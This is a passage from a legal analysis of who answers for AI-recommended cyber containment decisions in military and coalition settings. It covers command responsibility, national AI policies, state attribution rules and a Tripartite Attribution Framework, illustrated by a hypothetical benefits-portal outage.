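The commander is responsible for the decision and for the conditions in which others decided on the commander's behalf, such as who could approve what and how well they knew the AI tool. A 2023 political declaration on military AI, launched by the United States, asks commanders to "exercise appropriate care". *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI* interprets this as making conscious decisions that fit the context, informed by what the system does, the user's training on it, and knowledge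 of the target and its environment. This interpretation applies fairly easily to cyber operations, where the commander needs to know what a targeted server does and who depends on it.

### Command responsibility, element by element

Commanders can also be criminally responsible for what their subordinates do. Article 87 of Additional Protocol I requires states to make commanders prevent breaches of the law of war by their forces, suppress and report any that occur, and start disciplinary or criminal proceedings where appropriate. Under Article 86, a subordinate's breach does not absolve a superior who knew of it, or had information that should have revealed it, and failed to take all feasible measures to prevent or repress it.

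Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court (ICC), makes a similar failure a ground for conviction. To convict a military commander under it, a prosecutor has to prove all of the following:

1. *A crime.* Someone committed a crime within the court's jurisdiction, such as a war crime.
2. *Control.* The people who committed it were forces under the accused's effective command or authority. Practical power to prevent or punish matters more than a title.
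3. *Knowledge.* The accused knew, or in the circumstances should have known, that the forces were committing or about to commit such crimes.
4. *Failure to act.* The accused did not take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress the crimes, or to refer them for investigation.
5. *A causal link.* The crimes resulted from the accused's failure to control the forces properly.

Courts and scholars generally read "should have known" as stricter than the Protocol's wording, because it can also cover a commander who never asked for the information. The test for civilian superiors is more lenient and requires that they knew of the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them. If a civilian heads a centre staffed by soldiers, the outcome could therefore depend on which test applies.

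These elements are hard to prove even without AI. In 2016, the Congolese militia leader Jean-Pierre Bemba became the first person the ICC convicted under Article 28. The appeal judges overturned the conviction two years later, finding serious errors in the trial court's reasoning about whether he had taken all necessary and reasonable measures.

### Why the doctrine fits software errors poorly

Suppose an AI system wrongly recommends isolating a hospital's server during a war, and an analyst approves the recommendation in good faith. The commander would not be liable under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, however carelessly they ran the centre, because that article requires a subordinate to have committed a crime. Software cannot commit a crime, and the analyst did not commit one either, because war crimes generally require intent and knowledge, and an honest mistake about the facts can exclude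 both.

The knowledge element is also a problem. A commander who has read that a tool is wrong seven times out of ten knows that the tool is unreliable, but doesn't necessarily know that soldiers are about to commit war crimes.

Using AI doesn't exempt anyone from the doctrine of command responsibility. If an analyst knowingly cuts off a hospital to harm its patients, using an AI's recommendation as a pretext, and the commander finds out and does nothing, a prosecutor could argue the case in the ordinary way.

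### The proposal to treat AI as a subordinate

Some lawyers want courts to adapt the doctrine. Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, argue that commanders should supervise AI systems as "digital subordinates". Their article concerns Gaza, where Israel used two systems, Lavender and Gospel, to recommend people and buildings to strike. They cite press reports that analysts often spent only 20 seconds on each person Lavender marked, although its error rate was about 10%. Israel's military disputes such reporting and says its systems are meant to aid human analysis.

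Scharf and Bazzy base their argument on the different mental standards for soldiers and commanders. A soldier who relies on bad AI advice may lack the intent that a war crime requires, whereas the law judges commanders partly by what they should have known. If the AI counts as a subordinate, that lower standard applies to anyone who deploys it carelessly. The commander's duty to train subordinates then becomes a duty to design and test the system, and the duty to intervene becomes a duty to monitor the system and be able to stop it, while discipline still applies to people.

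They would also treat programmers and procurement officers as de facto commanders of Lavender, because a programmer who sets its threshold affects who dies, perhaps more than an officer in the field does.

The argument is strongest on the duty to seek information. A commander who could have learned a tool's error rate with one question shouldn't benefit from not asking. But Scharf and Bazzy accept that AI has no agency or intent, so even if a commander must supervise a "digital subordinate", the prosecutor still has no offence by that subordinate that the commander failed to prevent. The Rome Statute also forbids judges to extend the definition of a crime by analogy, and any defence lawyer would say that counting software among a commander's "forces" comes close to that. The control element also makes it hard to hold programmers responsible, because they usually can't halt an operation or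 punish anyone involved in it.

Scharf and Bazzy propose accessory liability as another option, partly because they reject strict liability, which would punish people without proof of fault. In 2014 the ICC convicted Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader, as an accessory to crimes in an attack on the village of Bogoro. He had helped arm the attackers and knew what they were likely to do. Scharf and Bazzy would similarly convict people who knowingly contribute to the use of a dangerously unreliable system. But Katanga helped people who meant to commit crimes. If an analyst and a vendor both want to stop hackers, neither has a criminal purpose that anyone could assist.

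On the other side, Dear and Pacholska, in *The Misguided Effort to Regulate Military AI*, argue that existing law is technology-neutral and already keeps humans accountable, so no new rules are necessary. Researchers at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) are more cautious. Bo, Bruun and Boulanin, in *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, examine how the existing rules on state and individual responsibility would work in practice. They warn that violations may be hard to discern, scrutinise and attribute to anyone. Boulanin and Bo (2023), in *Three lessons on the regulation of autonomous weapons systems*, use the current rules as a guide to what new regulation should add.

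Proof is hard partly because AI advice and human judgement get mixed. Marta Bo's *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative* (2025) points out that AI increasingly operates inside human targeting decisions, which makes human errors difficult to separate from machine errors. The same problem arises in network defence, where several tools may have filtered the evidence before an analyst sees it. Cyber operations have the advantage that computers log much of what happens. The logs may show when the analyst clicked, but any record of what the commander knew about the error rate is more likely to be in a briefing note.

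For containment decisions, the view that existing law suffices is the more convincing reading of criminal law. It also leaves most bad outages outside criminal law, which seems right because negligence that takes a website offline for an afternoon should not be tried as a war crime.

### Discipline and removal from command

Military discipline applies to much less serious failures. British and Australian service law make it an offence to perform a duty negligently, and the American offence of dereliction of duty also covers neglect. None of these offences requires an armed conflict or a subordinate's crime. A force can also reprimand officers or remove them from command administratively, without proving an offence.

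Filler, in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, gives the example of a ship's captain who is asleep when her crew negligently causes a collision. The navy relieves her anyway, because a captain is responsible for the ship even when absent from the bridge. Filler adds that navies don't punish leaders for every failure, but they do remove those who have failed to build an organisation that can act responsibly without constant supervision. In a security operations centre, the equivalent test is whether the commander set up a team that could handle bad AI advice while the commander is off duty.

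A US attack on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, shows how far criminal and administrative standards can differ. In October 2015, a US aircraft killed 42 people at the Médecins Sans Frontières hospital after those involved mistook it for a building held by the Taliban. The US military's investigation found violations of the law of armed conflict but no war crime, because the people responsible did not know they were striking a hospital. Sixteen people received administrative or disciplinary measures, including removal from command, but none faced criminal charges. Médecins Sans Frontières said the punishments were out of proportion to the deaths. AI played no known part, but if software misidentified a target, investigators would face the same question of what the people responsible knew.

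Administrative action is flexible, so it can be applied unfairly. Filler warns that senior leaders may claim they did not know how a system worked, leaving their subordinates to take the blame. Conversely, a force may dismiss one commander and stop investigating who bought the tool. Discipline works best when each person's duties were written down beforehand, and national AI policies are supposed to supply these missing descriptions.

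### Australia names an officer for each capability

Australia's defence portfolio has had its own AI rules since March 2026. The Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026) requires an identifiable official, the Accountable Officer, to answer for the actions, decisions and outcomes of each AI-enabled function. The policy covers administrative work as well as combat, and mentions protecting defence systems from cyber threats as a possible use.

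The role of Accountable Officer moves between people as a system goes from design to purchase to service. Before handing over, the outgoing officer must document and accept the system's risks and limitations and tell the successor about them. The transfer must also be recorded. Accountable Officers may delegate authority down the chain of command, but they remain accountable for the result. They also choose how humans control the system and must make sure users have suitable training.

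After a bad shutdown, an investigator could use this policy to identify the officer who put the tool into service and ask for the handover record, which should show whether that officer knew how often the tool was wrong. However, the policy's examples of an Accountable Officer are capability managers, capability sponsors and design authorities, who look after equipment and programmes. The commander who used the tool may be someone else, covered only by the policy's general rule that all officials are accountable for their own contributions.

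The policy also leaves a large gap for cyber operations because it doesn't cover the Australian Signals Directorate, the intelligence agency that leads the government's cyber security work and conducts offensive cyber operations. The directorate follows its own ethical framework for AI. In a joint operation, an investigator would have to find out which organisation's system produced the advice before asking for the system's Accountable Officer.

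### The UK names an officer for each organisation

The British policy is based on five ethical principles, one of which is responsibility. *What does Responsibility mean in the context of AI development* explains that this means clearly defined lines of human control, accountability and risk ownership. The UK Ministry of Defence's directive *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* turns its AI policy into instructions for staff.

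*Laying the Groundwork* (2025), from the UK Ministry of Defence, reports that each of the ministry's component organisations responded to the directive by nominating a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who makes sure that the organisation adopts and governs AI in line with policy. Like the accountable official in Australia's civilian policy, the officer may know nothing about a particular shutdown.

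*AI-Driven Command Decisions and Battlefield Recommendations*, a training case that accompanies the directive, comes closer to assigning responsibility for an outcome. In it, a commander follows AI advice based on flawed data about civilian movements and orders a strike. The case holds the commander ultimately accountable, the developers responsible for the system's accuracy, and the organisation responsible for training and guidelines. It also faults the system's design for not highlighting uncertainty. The work is divided the same way when the flawed data are about who uses a server. As training material, the case creates no legal duties.

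### The US directive excludes cyberspace

The most frequently cited American rule, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, doesn't apply to cyber operations. The directive, reissued in January 2023, governs autonomy in weapon systems, and its section on scope excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities". The weapons it covers must be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Those who authorise, direct or operate these weapons must do so with appropriate care and within the law of war.

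The directive also does not cover AI systems that only give advice, even when they recommend lethal strikes, as Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems*. They propose extending it to these systems and designating a specific person in the chain of command as accountable for each engagement in which AI generates targets or recommends lethal force. If the department adopted that proposal but kept the cyberspace exclusion, the directive still would not cover a system that recommends isolating servers.

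On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The update was still pending when Just Security published *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* on 24 July. The deadline passed on 3 September, and the department does not appear to have published a new version, so the 2023 exclusion seems to remain in force.

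According to Small Wars Journal (2026), NSPM-11 also orders an AI governance policy for national security systems, which M-25-21 leaves out, and asks that this policy be as consistent with M-25-21 as is appropriate. This provision may matter more for network defence. If the new policy copies the requirement for signed risk acceptance, a military unit that monitors a civilian service could no longer avoid that requirement. The journal adds that commanders at every level remain personally accountable under the memorandum. This principle is useful, but it doesn't specify how much checking by a commander is enough.

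For now, the broadest American standard is the Defense Department's 2020 AI ethical principles. They require personnel to use appropriate judgement and care and to remain responsible for the AI they develop, deploy and use. The principles can apply to cyber operations, but they do not specify which officer is responsible.

*Test and Evaluation of Cyberspace Effects and Enabling Capabilities* (2026), an instruction from the Department of War (the newer name for the Department of Defense), has been in force since 15 July. It assigns responsibilities for testing cyber capabilities and standardises their evaluation. Test results could show what a commander should have known about a tool, but they don't determine who answers for using it. The department's AI strategy treats speed as decisive and requires monthly reports on how fast its leading AI projects deploy, according to Holland & Knight's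 *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). An officer who delays one of these projects to measure a tool's false alarms will therefore have to report slower deployment.

### Legal review before use

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to review whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. Under Australia's defence policy, staff should seek legal advice on AI in weapon systems at the earliest opportunity. It is less clear when an AI system for cyber operations needs an Article 36 review.

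Most of what a commander has to check depends on whether the legal adviser considers a cyber operation an attack. The Protocol defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, but cyber operations often stop a system from working without physically damaging anything. The Lieber Institute's *AI-Enabled Offensive Cyber Operations* (2025), by the Dutch officers Eric Pouw and Peter Pijpers, gives the example of two states that use the same AI-driven malware against a common enemy. The malware chooses its own targets and disables military systems, with severe effects on civilians. One state calls this an attack, so it must verify targets and weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage. The other calls it an ordinary military operation and considers itself free of those rules, though it must still take constant care to spare civilians.

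Pouw and Pijpers argue that many of the legal problems with AI-enabled cyber operations come from cyberspace or from AI in general. For instance, a server carries no visible sign of who uses it, which makes verification difficult with or without AI. They also think most offensive cyber operations take place in peacetime, when the law of armed conflict doesn't apply.

A tool that recommends isolating servers on its own side's network is even further from the Protocol's concerns. It uses no violence against an adversary, so it probably isn't a weapon and probably needs no Article 36 review. Someone still has to check that the unit has legal authority to shut down the affected services. Defenders can find out in advance what each server does by asking the service owner, which is rarely possible on an enemy's network.

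Even when a review takes place, it can go out of date, because an adaptive system may later behave differently or a vendor may replace the underlying model. Perry World House's *Designing Lawful Military AI* also questions whether reviews can cover how and in what context a decision-support system is used, as well as the system itself. How a tool is used matters a great deal for containment, because a model that is harmless when the service owner must agree to each shutdown may be dangerous when a tired analyst can act alone. A sensible review would examine the tool together with its approval procedure, and would be reopened when either changes.

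### Ninety seconds to decide

The Cove, the Australian Army's website for professional discussion, published an essay about a commander who has to judge AI advice faster than anyone can audit it. A coalition partner's system recommends a target with a confidence of 0.94. The commander, who neither built nor reviewed the system, has 90 seconds to authorise the strike, and the legal officer has 30 seconds to advise. The commander asks whether the partner's standard or their own applies, improvises a check with the partner's intelligence staff, and authorises the strike. The essay attributes the good outcome to luck.

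The paper criticises Australian policy for setting out principles without an operational standard for this situation. American policy refers to appropriate human judgement, British policy to appropriate human oversight, and NATO policy to appropriate judgement and care. A commander could meet any of these requirements on paper without knowing what to do in the 90 seconds. The law of armed conflict still applies, and the decision is judged under it by what a reasonable commander would have done. But no published Australian doctrine explains what a reasonable commander would do with such advice.

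The essay proposes that units write their own procedures in the meantime. In one example, the legal officer works through a short script: Can we verify the target independently of the AI? Where did the data come from? Do our own rules authorise this, whatever standard the partner built into the tool? What would you ask if you had ten more seconds? The essay offers no evidence that people can get through these questions in the time available, so units would have to test the script in exercises.

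The essay is about strikes, but its questions about verification, data and authority apply directly to decisions about a server. Its question about whether the target is lawful doesn't apply as directly, and a cyber unit could replace it with "Who loses what if the AI is wrong?"

Isolating a server also differs from a strike because someone can usually reconnect the server. A commander can therefore more easily defend acting in 90 seconds on weak evidence if the team then checks the alert and restores the service within minutes. If nobody checks, the commander has a second failure to explain, and time pressure does little to excuse it.

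### The benefits portal under military command

The benefits portal's operations centre may have military staff. Suppose the analyst who approved the shutdown is a soldier and an officer from the portal's own state commands the centre. Criminal command responsibility does not apply, because there was no armed conflict and nobody committed a war crime.

In disciplinary terms, the analyst is accountable for what they did in the 90 seconds. Skipping a call to the service owner may be negligence if the procedure required one. If the procedure required only a click, the analyst followed it, and attention moves to whoever wrote and approved the procedure.

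The commander has to explain why a single analyst could close a public service. The commander either knew the 28% figure or could have asked for it. A staff officer who had the figure and left it out of the briefing shares the responsibility. The legal adviser should have told the commander whether the centre had the power to close a civilian service, at least if anyone asked for advice on the procedure.

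The commander must also account for why the portal stayed down for six hours. The 90-second approval explains only why it went down. Someone was, or should have been, assigned to check the alert once the server was offline.

The commander can take the analyst off the next shift but probably can't punish them, because soldiers on loan normally remain under their own state's discipline.

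## Dividing responsibility among coalition states

An analyst on loan normally stays under the discipline of the state that sent them, but that doesn't settle which state is responsible for the analyst's work. International law determines this through attribution of conduct, which treats the act of a person or body as the act of a state or an international organisation.

Most of the rules for dividing responsibility among states are in the Articles on State Responsibility, which the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed in 2001. The Articles aren't a treaty, but governments and courts accept most of them as customary law. The Tallinn Manual 2.0 (2017) applies the Articles to cyber operations. Independent lawyers wrote the manual at the invitation of a NATO-accredited research centre in Estonia, and it isn't binding.

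Under these rules, an investigator first finds out which state's organ acted and whose instructions it followed, then looks for states that knowingly helped, and finally asks whether several states are responsible for the same act.

### A mistake is not always a breach

A state is internationally responsible only if an act is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. Many mistaken shutdowns breach no obligation. In the portal case, the host state (the one whose service went down) had let the centre guard its network, and no human rights treaty requires a benefits website to be available without interruption. Six hours of accidental downtime is probably not a breach, though refusing to accept late claims afterwards might be.

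A breach is more likely when the harm crosses a border. Suppose the identity server also handled logins for a hospital in a neighbouring state. According to a review of NATO allies' published positions, summarised by ComplexDiscovery, most allies think a cyber operation can violate another state's sovereignty, and would probably find a violation if it caused injury or physical damage. The UK, with some support from the United States, treats sovereignty as a guiding principle rather than a rule that a state can breach. Two coalition members could therefore contribute to the same shutdown and disagree about whether it was unlawful. NATO Allied Command Transformation, which works on the alliance's future capabilities, acknowledges that how international law applies to cyber activities is still evolving.

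Attribution is worth working out even if nobody broke international law, because governments dividing the bill will argue about the same facts.

### Whose organ acted

Under Article 4 of the UN General Assembly's *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), the conduct of any state organ is an act of that state, whatever the organ's function or rank. Organs include any person or entity with that status under the state's own law, as soldiers and civil servants normally have. Under Article 7, the state is still responsible when an organ acting in its official capacity exceeds its authority or disobeys instructions.

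The people who use an AI system may be state organs, even though the system itself is not. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026) argues that Article 4 is therefore the right rule for a state's own AI. If a military cyber command fields the system, the command's conduct is the state's conduct, whether a person or a machine carried out the action.

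Article 8 covers private people who act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. Control is hard to prove. In the *Nicaragua* case (1986), the International Court of Justice held that the United States was not responsible for everything the Contra rebels did, even though it had financed, organised and equipped them and helped select their targets. Cases involving a specific instruction are simpler. If a state tells a contractor to isolate a server and the contractor does so, the act is attributed to the state.

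The loaned analyst is presumably an official or soldier of the contributing state, so the inquiry starts with that state. If the analyst had no authority to isolate the identity server, the governments can argue about that, but Article 7 prevents either of them from disowning the approval for that reason.

According to the Tallinn Manual, a cyber operation's origin in government infrastructure is usually too little evidence to attribute the operation to that government. A record that the shutdown command came from a contributing state's workstation therefore doesn't show who directed the person using it.

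### Whose instructions the analyst followed

Article 6 can move attribution from the contributing state to the host state. It applies when the contributing state places an organ at the host's disposal and the organ exercises the host's governmental authority. Rule 16 of the Tallinn Manual includes the same test for cyber operations. The host must have exclusive direction and control of the organ, so if troops help an ally but stay under their own state's command, their conduct is still attributed to their own state.

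A British consul in Persia lost papers entrusted to him while he was temporarily in charge of the French consulate, and in 1931 an arbitrator held that Britain was not responsible for his negligence in that role. The European Commission of Human Rights reached the opposite result in 1977 for Swiss police who worked in Liechtenstein. Switzerland had not placed the officers at Liechtenstein's disposal, because Swiss law alone governed them and they were exercising Switzerland's authority with Liechtenstein's consent. Judges on loan act for the state whose court they sit in, even if their home state still pays their salaries.

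The loaned analyst used the host agency's power to secure its own network, which satisfies the condition about governmental authority. The rest depends on who directed the analyst:

- If the analyst followed the host's procedure, reported to the host's duty officer and took no orders from home about containment, the approval is the host state's act alone. The contributing state's power to punish misconduct probably doesn't change this, provided it does not use that power to steer daily work.
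- If the contributing state had ordered its analysts to isolate any identity server the AI system flagged, and the analyst obeyed, the host did not have exclusive direction. The approval then remains the contributing state's act.
- If a board of all three states ran the centre and wrote the procedure, the centre may be a joint organ. The approval would then be attributable to all three. Joint staffing alone does not prove this, because three states can supply people to a centre that only one of them directs.

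Nobody in a distant capital is likely to have given an order during the 90 seconds. The relevant instructions were probably written months earlier, as standing orders and response procedures, so the best evidence is the procedure the analyst was following and the signature on it.

### When an international organisation runs the centre

The test is different if an organisation such as NATO runs the centre. In 2011 the International Law Commission adopted separate articles on the responsibility of international organisations. Under Article 7, a loaned organ's conduct is the organisation's act if the organisation has effective control over that conduct. According to the Commission's commentary (*Progetto di articoli sulla responsabilità internazionale delle organizzazioni internazionali*, 2011), this rule covers people who still act partly for their home state. Peacekeepers are the usual example,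 because their own state keeps the power to discipline and prosecute them. If a state fully seconds someone, only the organisation is responsible for that person's conduct.

Investigators and courts have looked at who gave the orders in practice. A UN inquiry into attacks on peacekeepers in Somalia found that the force commander did not effectively control several national contingents, which kept seeking orders from home before carrying out his. A Brussels court held that a Belgian commander's decision to abandon a refugee camp in Kigali in April 1994 was attributable to Belgium, not to the UN mission in Rwanda.

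Courts disagree about how closely a state or organisation must control an act to be responsible for it. In *Behrami* (2007), the European Court of Human Rights attributed the conduct of NATO-led troops in Kosovo to the UN because the Security Council kept "ultimate authority and control". The Commission doubts this reasoning in its commentary, because ultimate control hardly implies any role in the act itself. In 2011 a Dutch appeal court counted the ability to prevent an act as a form of control. It held the Netherlands responsible for its part in the events that led to the deaths of three men at Srebrenica, who were killed by Bosnian Serb forces after having to leave the Dutch peacekeepers' compound.

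Suppose NATO ran the centre and the contributing state had a right to veto shutdowns but did not use it. NATO would probably have had effective control over the approval. The veto is weak evidence that the contributing state could have prevented the approval, because nobody could have exercised it within 90 seconds. If the host state ran the centre instead, the same veto would make it harder to attribute the approval to the host under Article 6, which requires the host's direction to be exclusive.

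### Who knowingly helped

A state can also be responsible for helping another state act unlawfully. Article 16 applies if the helper knew the circumstances that made the act unlawful and the act would also have been unlawful for the helper. The article's text mentions only knowledge, but the Commission also expected the helper to intend to facilitate the act, and lawyers still argue about this. The help must contribute significantly to the act but need not be essential.

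Article 14 of the 2011 articles applies a matching rule to international organisations (Centre for International Law, *2011 Draft Articles on the Responsibility of International Organizations*, 2011).

A state that lends an analyst, a data feed or an AI tool clearly helps the host. But even if the contributing state knew that the tool was right only 28% of the time, it did not thereby know that the host was about to break international law. The knowledge element of a commander's criminal responsibility raises a similar difficulty. If the portal's shutdown breached no obligation, nobody assisted a wrongful act.

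The result could change if the host used the same tool to lock members of a minority out of their benefits. A partner that learned of this and kept supplying data to make it possible would face a serious risk of responsibility under Article 16. Coalition members therefore need to know how the host uses their contributions, and should stop contributing if the misuse is serious enough.

### When several states are responsible

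Under Article 47, if several states are responsible for the same wrongful act, the injured state can hold each of them responsible. It cannot recover more than its loss, and the states that pay may be able to seek contributions from the others. The article does not specify each state's share.

Nauru tested this approach by suing only Australia over phosphate mining that had ruined much of the island, although Australia, New Zealand and the UK had jointly administered it. Australia objected that the other two had to be part of the case, but in 1992 the International Court of Justice let the claim proceed. The Court left open whether Australia alone would owe full compensation. Australia later settled and agreed to pay in instalments, and the other two governments contributed.

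The International Court of Justice won't decide a claim against one state if it would first have to rule on the conduct of an absent state that hasn't consented. A case against a state that only helped another is especially likely to fail for this reason, because the help is wrongful only if the other state's act was.

States can also contribute to the same harm through separate acts. In the *Corfu Channel* case (1949), Albania was responsible to Britain for failing to warn British ships about mines that another state had apparently laid. In the portal case, the host agency accepted an arrangement that let a lone analyst isolate the identity server, and its staff took six hours to restore the service. Those acts are attributable to the host state under Article 4, even if the analyst's approval is attributable to a contributing state. If the neighbouring hospital had suffered from the outage,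 its government could rely on all of these acts.

### National caveats and information limits

Governments usually restrict what their personnel may do in a multinational operation. These restrictions are called national caveats. *Warfare integration and implications* (Ira, Brach and colleagues, 2021), a study for the European army forum Finabel, treats them as part of the command structure of multinational units.

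A caveat's wording can affect attribution. "Our analysts may not isolate civilian servers" limits what the host can ask for but does not direct what the analyst does, whereas "Our analysts must ask us before isolating a civilian server" gives the home state a part in the decision. This difference matters under the public rules on attribution, but governments often keep their caveats confidential, and the rules do not establish who pays for damage that a caveat causes. Without a rule on this, the host might bear the loss if an attack spreads while an analyst waits for permission.

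JAPCC's *Sharing Cyber Capabilities within the Alliance*, from a NATO-accredited centre for air power, explains that allies hold back cyber tools because an adversary can copy a tool once someone has used it, then fix the weakness that made it work. A state that offers a cyber effect must therefore either reveal more than it wants to or ask its allies to rely on something they can't check.

The same difficulty affects AI advice. The National Interest's *Shared Responsibility*, a 2022 commentary on US coalitions, discussed how partners would cope when one country's AI system passes its outputs to another country's analysts and operators. It found that earlier efforts had focused on broad principles and technical matters such as data labelling, and had paid too little attention to joint decisions. In the portal case, the state that owns the tool might classify the 28% figure because it reveals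 how the detector works. A foreign analyst could then receive the recommendation without the number needed to judge it. The state that withheld the figure would owe its partners an explanation, even if it had not violated international law.

### NATO's voluntary cyber effects

NATO doesn't seek offensive cyber capabilities of its own. Its public arrangement for controlling offensive cyber operations is called Sovereign Cyber Effects Provided Voluntarily by Allies (SCEPVA). A NATO commander asks for an effect, such as disrupting an enemy's communications, and an ally may agree to produce it.

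NATO's January 2020 doctrine on cyberspace operations, since superseded, states that "any form of command or control" over the forces involved remains with the contributing nation. A NATO official quoted in Breaking Defense's *NATO will integrate offensive cyber by member states* (2018) called a cyber effect supplied by an ally a voluntary contribution "under the national responsibility". A legal adviser to US Army Cyber Command confirmed that the NATO commander would not have command and control over the effect, according to Defense News' *Here are the problems offensive cyber poses for NATO* (2019). *Not a Flaw, but by Design* (2026), from NATO's centre of excellence for command and control (C2COE), reports that allies still keep full national control over planning and execution, and defends this as a practical response to sovereignty.

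Attribution is fairly simple because a national organ acts on national instructions, so under Article 4 the contributing state answers for the operation. Requesting the operation does not give NATO effective control over it, although Article 14 could still apply if NATO knowingly helped with an unlawful operation. The doctrine requires allies to follow international law and their own national law, so two allies offering the same effect may face different legal limits.

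The doctrine does not settle who compensates a third state whose systems the operation damages. It refers to a 2018 framework document for the details of the scheme, but NATO has not made that document public. The terms on which an ally agrees to a particular operation are also secret.

SCEPVA would not cover the loaned analyst in a centre like the fictional one, even if NATO ran it. Under the doctrine, SCEPVA applies to operations that go beyond NATO's own systems and the networks it has permission to access, whatever their purpose. A defensive action on an outsider's network goes through SCEPVA, but isolating a server on a network that NATO is authorised to defend is an ordinary defensive operation. The clear rule for offensive operations is therefore little help with the kind of mistake in the portal case.

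### US teams on partners' networks

US Cyber Command sends teams to look for intruders on other countries' networks at those countries' invitation. It has carried out these "hunt forward" operations in Estonia, Lithuania, Ukraine and elsewhere. Cyber Command describes the operations as defensive and says that its teams find malicious activity and the host country deals with it.

Attribution depends largely on which state's personnel act and on whose orders. If a US team's AI tool flags a server and a Lithuanian official disconnects it, the shutdown is Lithuania's act and the American contribution is advice. If a US operator disconnects the server on American orders, the act is likely attributable to the United States under Article 4. The mission agreements are usually unpublished, so outsiders can't tell who may act in an emergency, who keeps the data, or whether the host can see how often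 the tool is wrong.

The public rules on who pays are clearer when the countries are NATO allies and the personnel are physically present in the host state. Article VIII of the 1951 NATO Status of Forces Agreement covers damage that visiting forces do to third parties in the course of their duties. The host state handles the claim as it would a claim against its own forces. If the sending state alone is responsible, it pays 75% of the compensation and the host pays 25%. If both are responsible, they normally pay equal shares.

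This agreement could cover the loaned analyst if the analyst is a soldier from a NATO ally working in the host state. But the claimants would still need a valid claim under the host's law, which may not compensate people for a delayed application. An analyst who approved the shutdown from their home country would probably fall outside the agreement, because it concerns forces visiting another state's territory.

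### EU response teams and the Cybersecurity Reserve

The EU has two ways of sending help, which raise different problems. The first is the Cyber Rapid Response Teams, a Lithuanian-led project in which several member states lend experts to joint teams. The teams can help EU members, EU institutions and partner countries that request it. The project activated a team to help Ukraine in February 2022.

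Public descriptions of the project show that the experts come from national governments and that teams deploy on request, but they don't show whether the receiving state has exclusive direction over each expert, as Article 6 requires. The division of costs after a mistaken shutdown also depends on arrangements between the governments involved. If a Dutch expert in one of these teams isolated a Moldovan hospital's server, investigators would need the deployment terms to determine which state's act it was.

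The EU Cybersecurity Reserve instead uses approved private companies to help respond to serious incidents. The Cyber Solidarity Act, an EU regulation in force since February 2025, created the reserve. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, runs most of it with EU funding. Member states' authorities, EU institutions and some associated countries can request help.

The regulation is unusually explicit about liability. Each company must have an agreement with the user it helps, and that agreement must include liability terms. The European Commission and ENISA bear no contractual liability for damage that the services cause to third parties. This exclusion has little effect on people who can't reach a hospital or file a claim, because they usually have no contract with either institution and would have to rely on other forms of liability.

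Attribution again depends on whether the state gave instructions. If a state tells a Reserve company to disconnect a server, Article 8 attributes the act to that state. If the company acted on its own judgement, the state may still be responsible for having given it that power. The individual agreements, which contain the financial details, are not normally public.

### The Tripartite Attribution Framework

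In a coalition, the state that owns a system is often not the one that uses it, and the Tripartite Attribution Framework is meant to reflect this. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) sets out the framework's three levels: technical, operational and command attribution. The levels are independent, so showing whose system acted does not show who deployed it.

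The paper applies the framework to three cyber operations. Stuxnet damaged Iranian nuclear equipment and was discovered in 2010. NotPetya, which the United States attributes to Russian military intelligence, spread from Ukraine in 2017 and caused an estimated $10 billion in damage. The United States attributes Volt Typhoon, a campaign inside US infrastructure, to China.

| Level | Legal test | Result for an attack | Result for the portal's AI advice |
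|---|---|---|---|
| Technical: whose system acted? | Forensic evidence, under the Tallinn Manual's Rule 15 | NotPetya: satisfied by reused code and overlapping infrastructure | The system is easy to identify, but it only made a recommendation |
| Operational: who deployed it? | A record of who configured and activated it, under Article 4 | Stuxnet: not satisfied, because no authorisation record is public | The host agency or a joint board, depending on who authorised its use |
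| Command: who commanded it? | What the commander knew or should have known, under Article 28 of the Rome Statute | Volt Typhoon: impossible to resolve from public evidence | No result, because nobody committed a crime |

For attacks, the framework is more useful as a list of evidence to collect than as a statement of the law. Article 4 does not require investigators to find the authorisation record or name the unit. If they can show that some organ of a state carried out an attack, the state is responsible even if they never learn which commander signed the order. The command level also concerns an individual's criminal guilt, which is separate from a state's responsibility.

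The examples don't test the framework's treatment of AI very well either. Stuxnet and NotPetya ran on fixed instructions, and the public evidence about Volt Typhoon mainly concerns intruders misusing ordinary administration tools. In NATO's voluntary scheme, the same state usually owns, deploys and commands the capability, so separating the levels adds little. Separating them is more useful in a pooled defence centre, where one state may own the tool, another may set its threshold and a third may employ the person using it.

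That is also where the framework has its largest gap, because it has no level for the person who accepts the advice. In the portal case, an investigator could complete all three levels without asking whose instructions the analyst was following, which determines attribution under Article 6. Nayak and colleagues deliberately leave this situation out, because their definition of an autonomous cyber weapon excludes systems in which a human authorises each action.

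The framework can be adapted to cases where an AI system gives advice. An investigator would ask whose system made the recommendation, who authorised its use, who accepted the recommendation, and on whose instructions. At the command level, the ordinary duties of the person in charge would replace the criminal test. With these changes, the framework would be a useful template for an incident file, but the Articles would still determine which state is responsible.

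Malik and colleagues also propose a fourth level, democratic oversight. A government would have to notify a legislative oversight body within 72 hours of authorising an autonomous offensive system that could affect civilian infrastructure. They examined six national oversight arrangements and concluded that at most one, the US congressional intelligence committees, could lawfully receive such a notice today. In the UK and Australia, for example, the laws that give such bodies access to secrets also restrict their scrutiny of current operations. The proposal excludes purely defensive tools to avoid discouraging their use, so no parliament would learn about the portal's AI system through this route, although defensive tools can also harm civilians.

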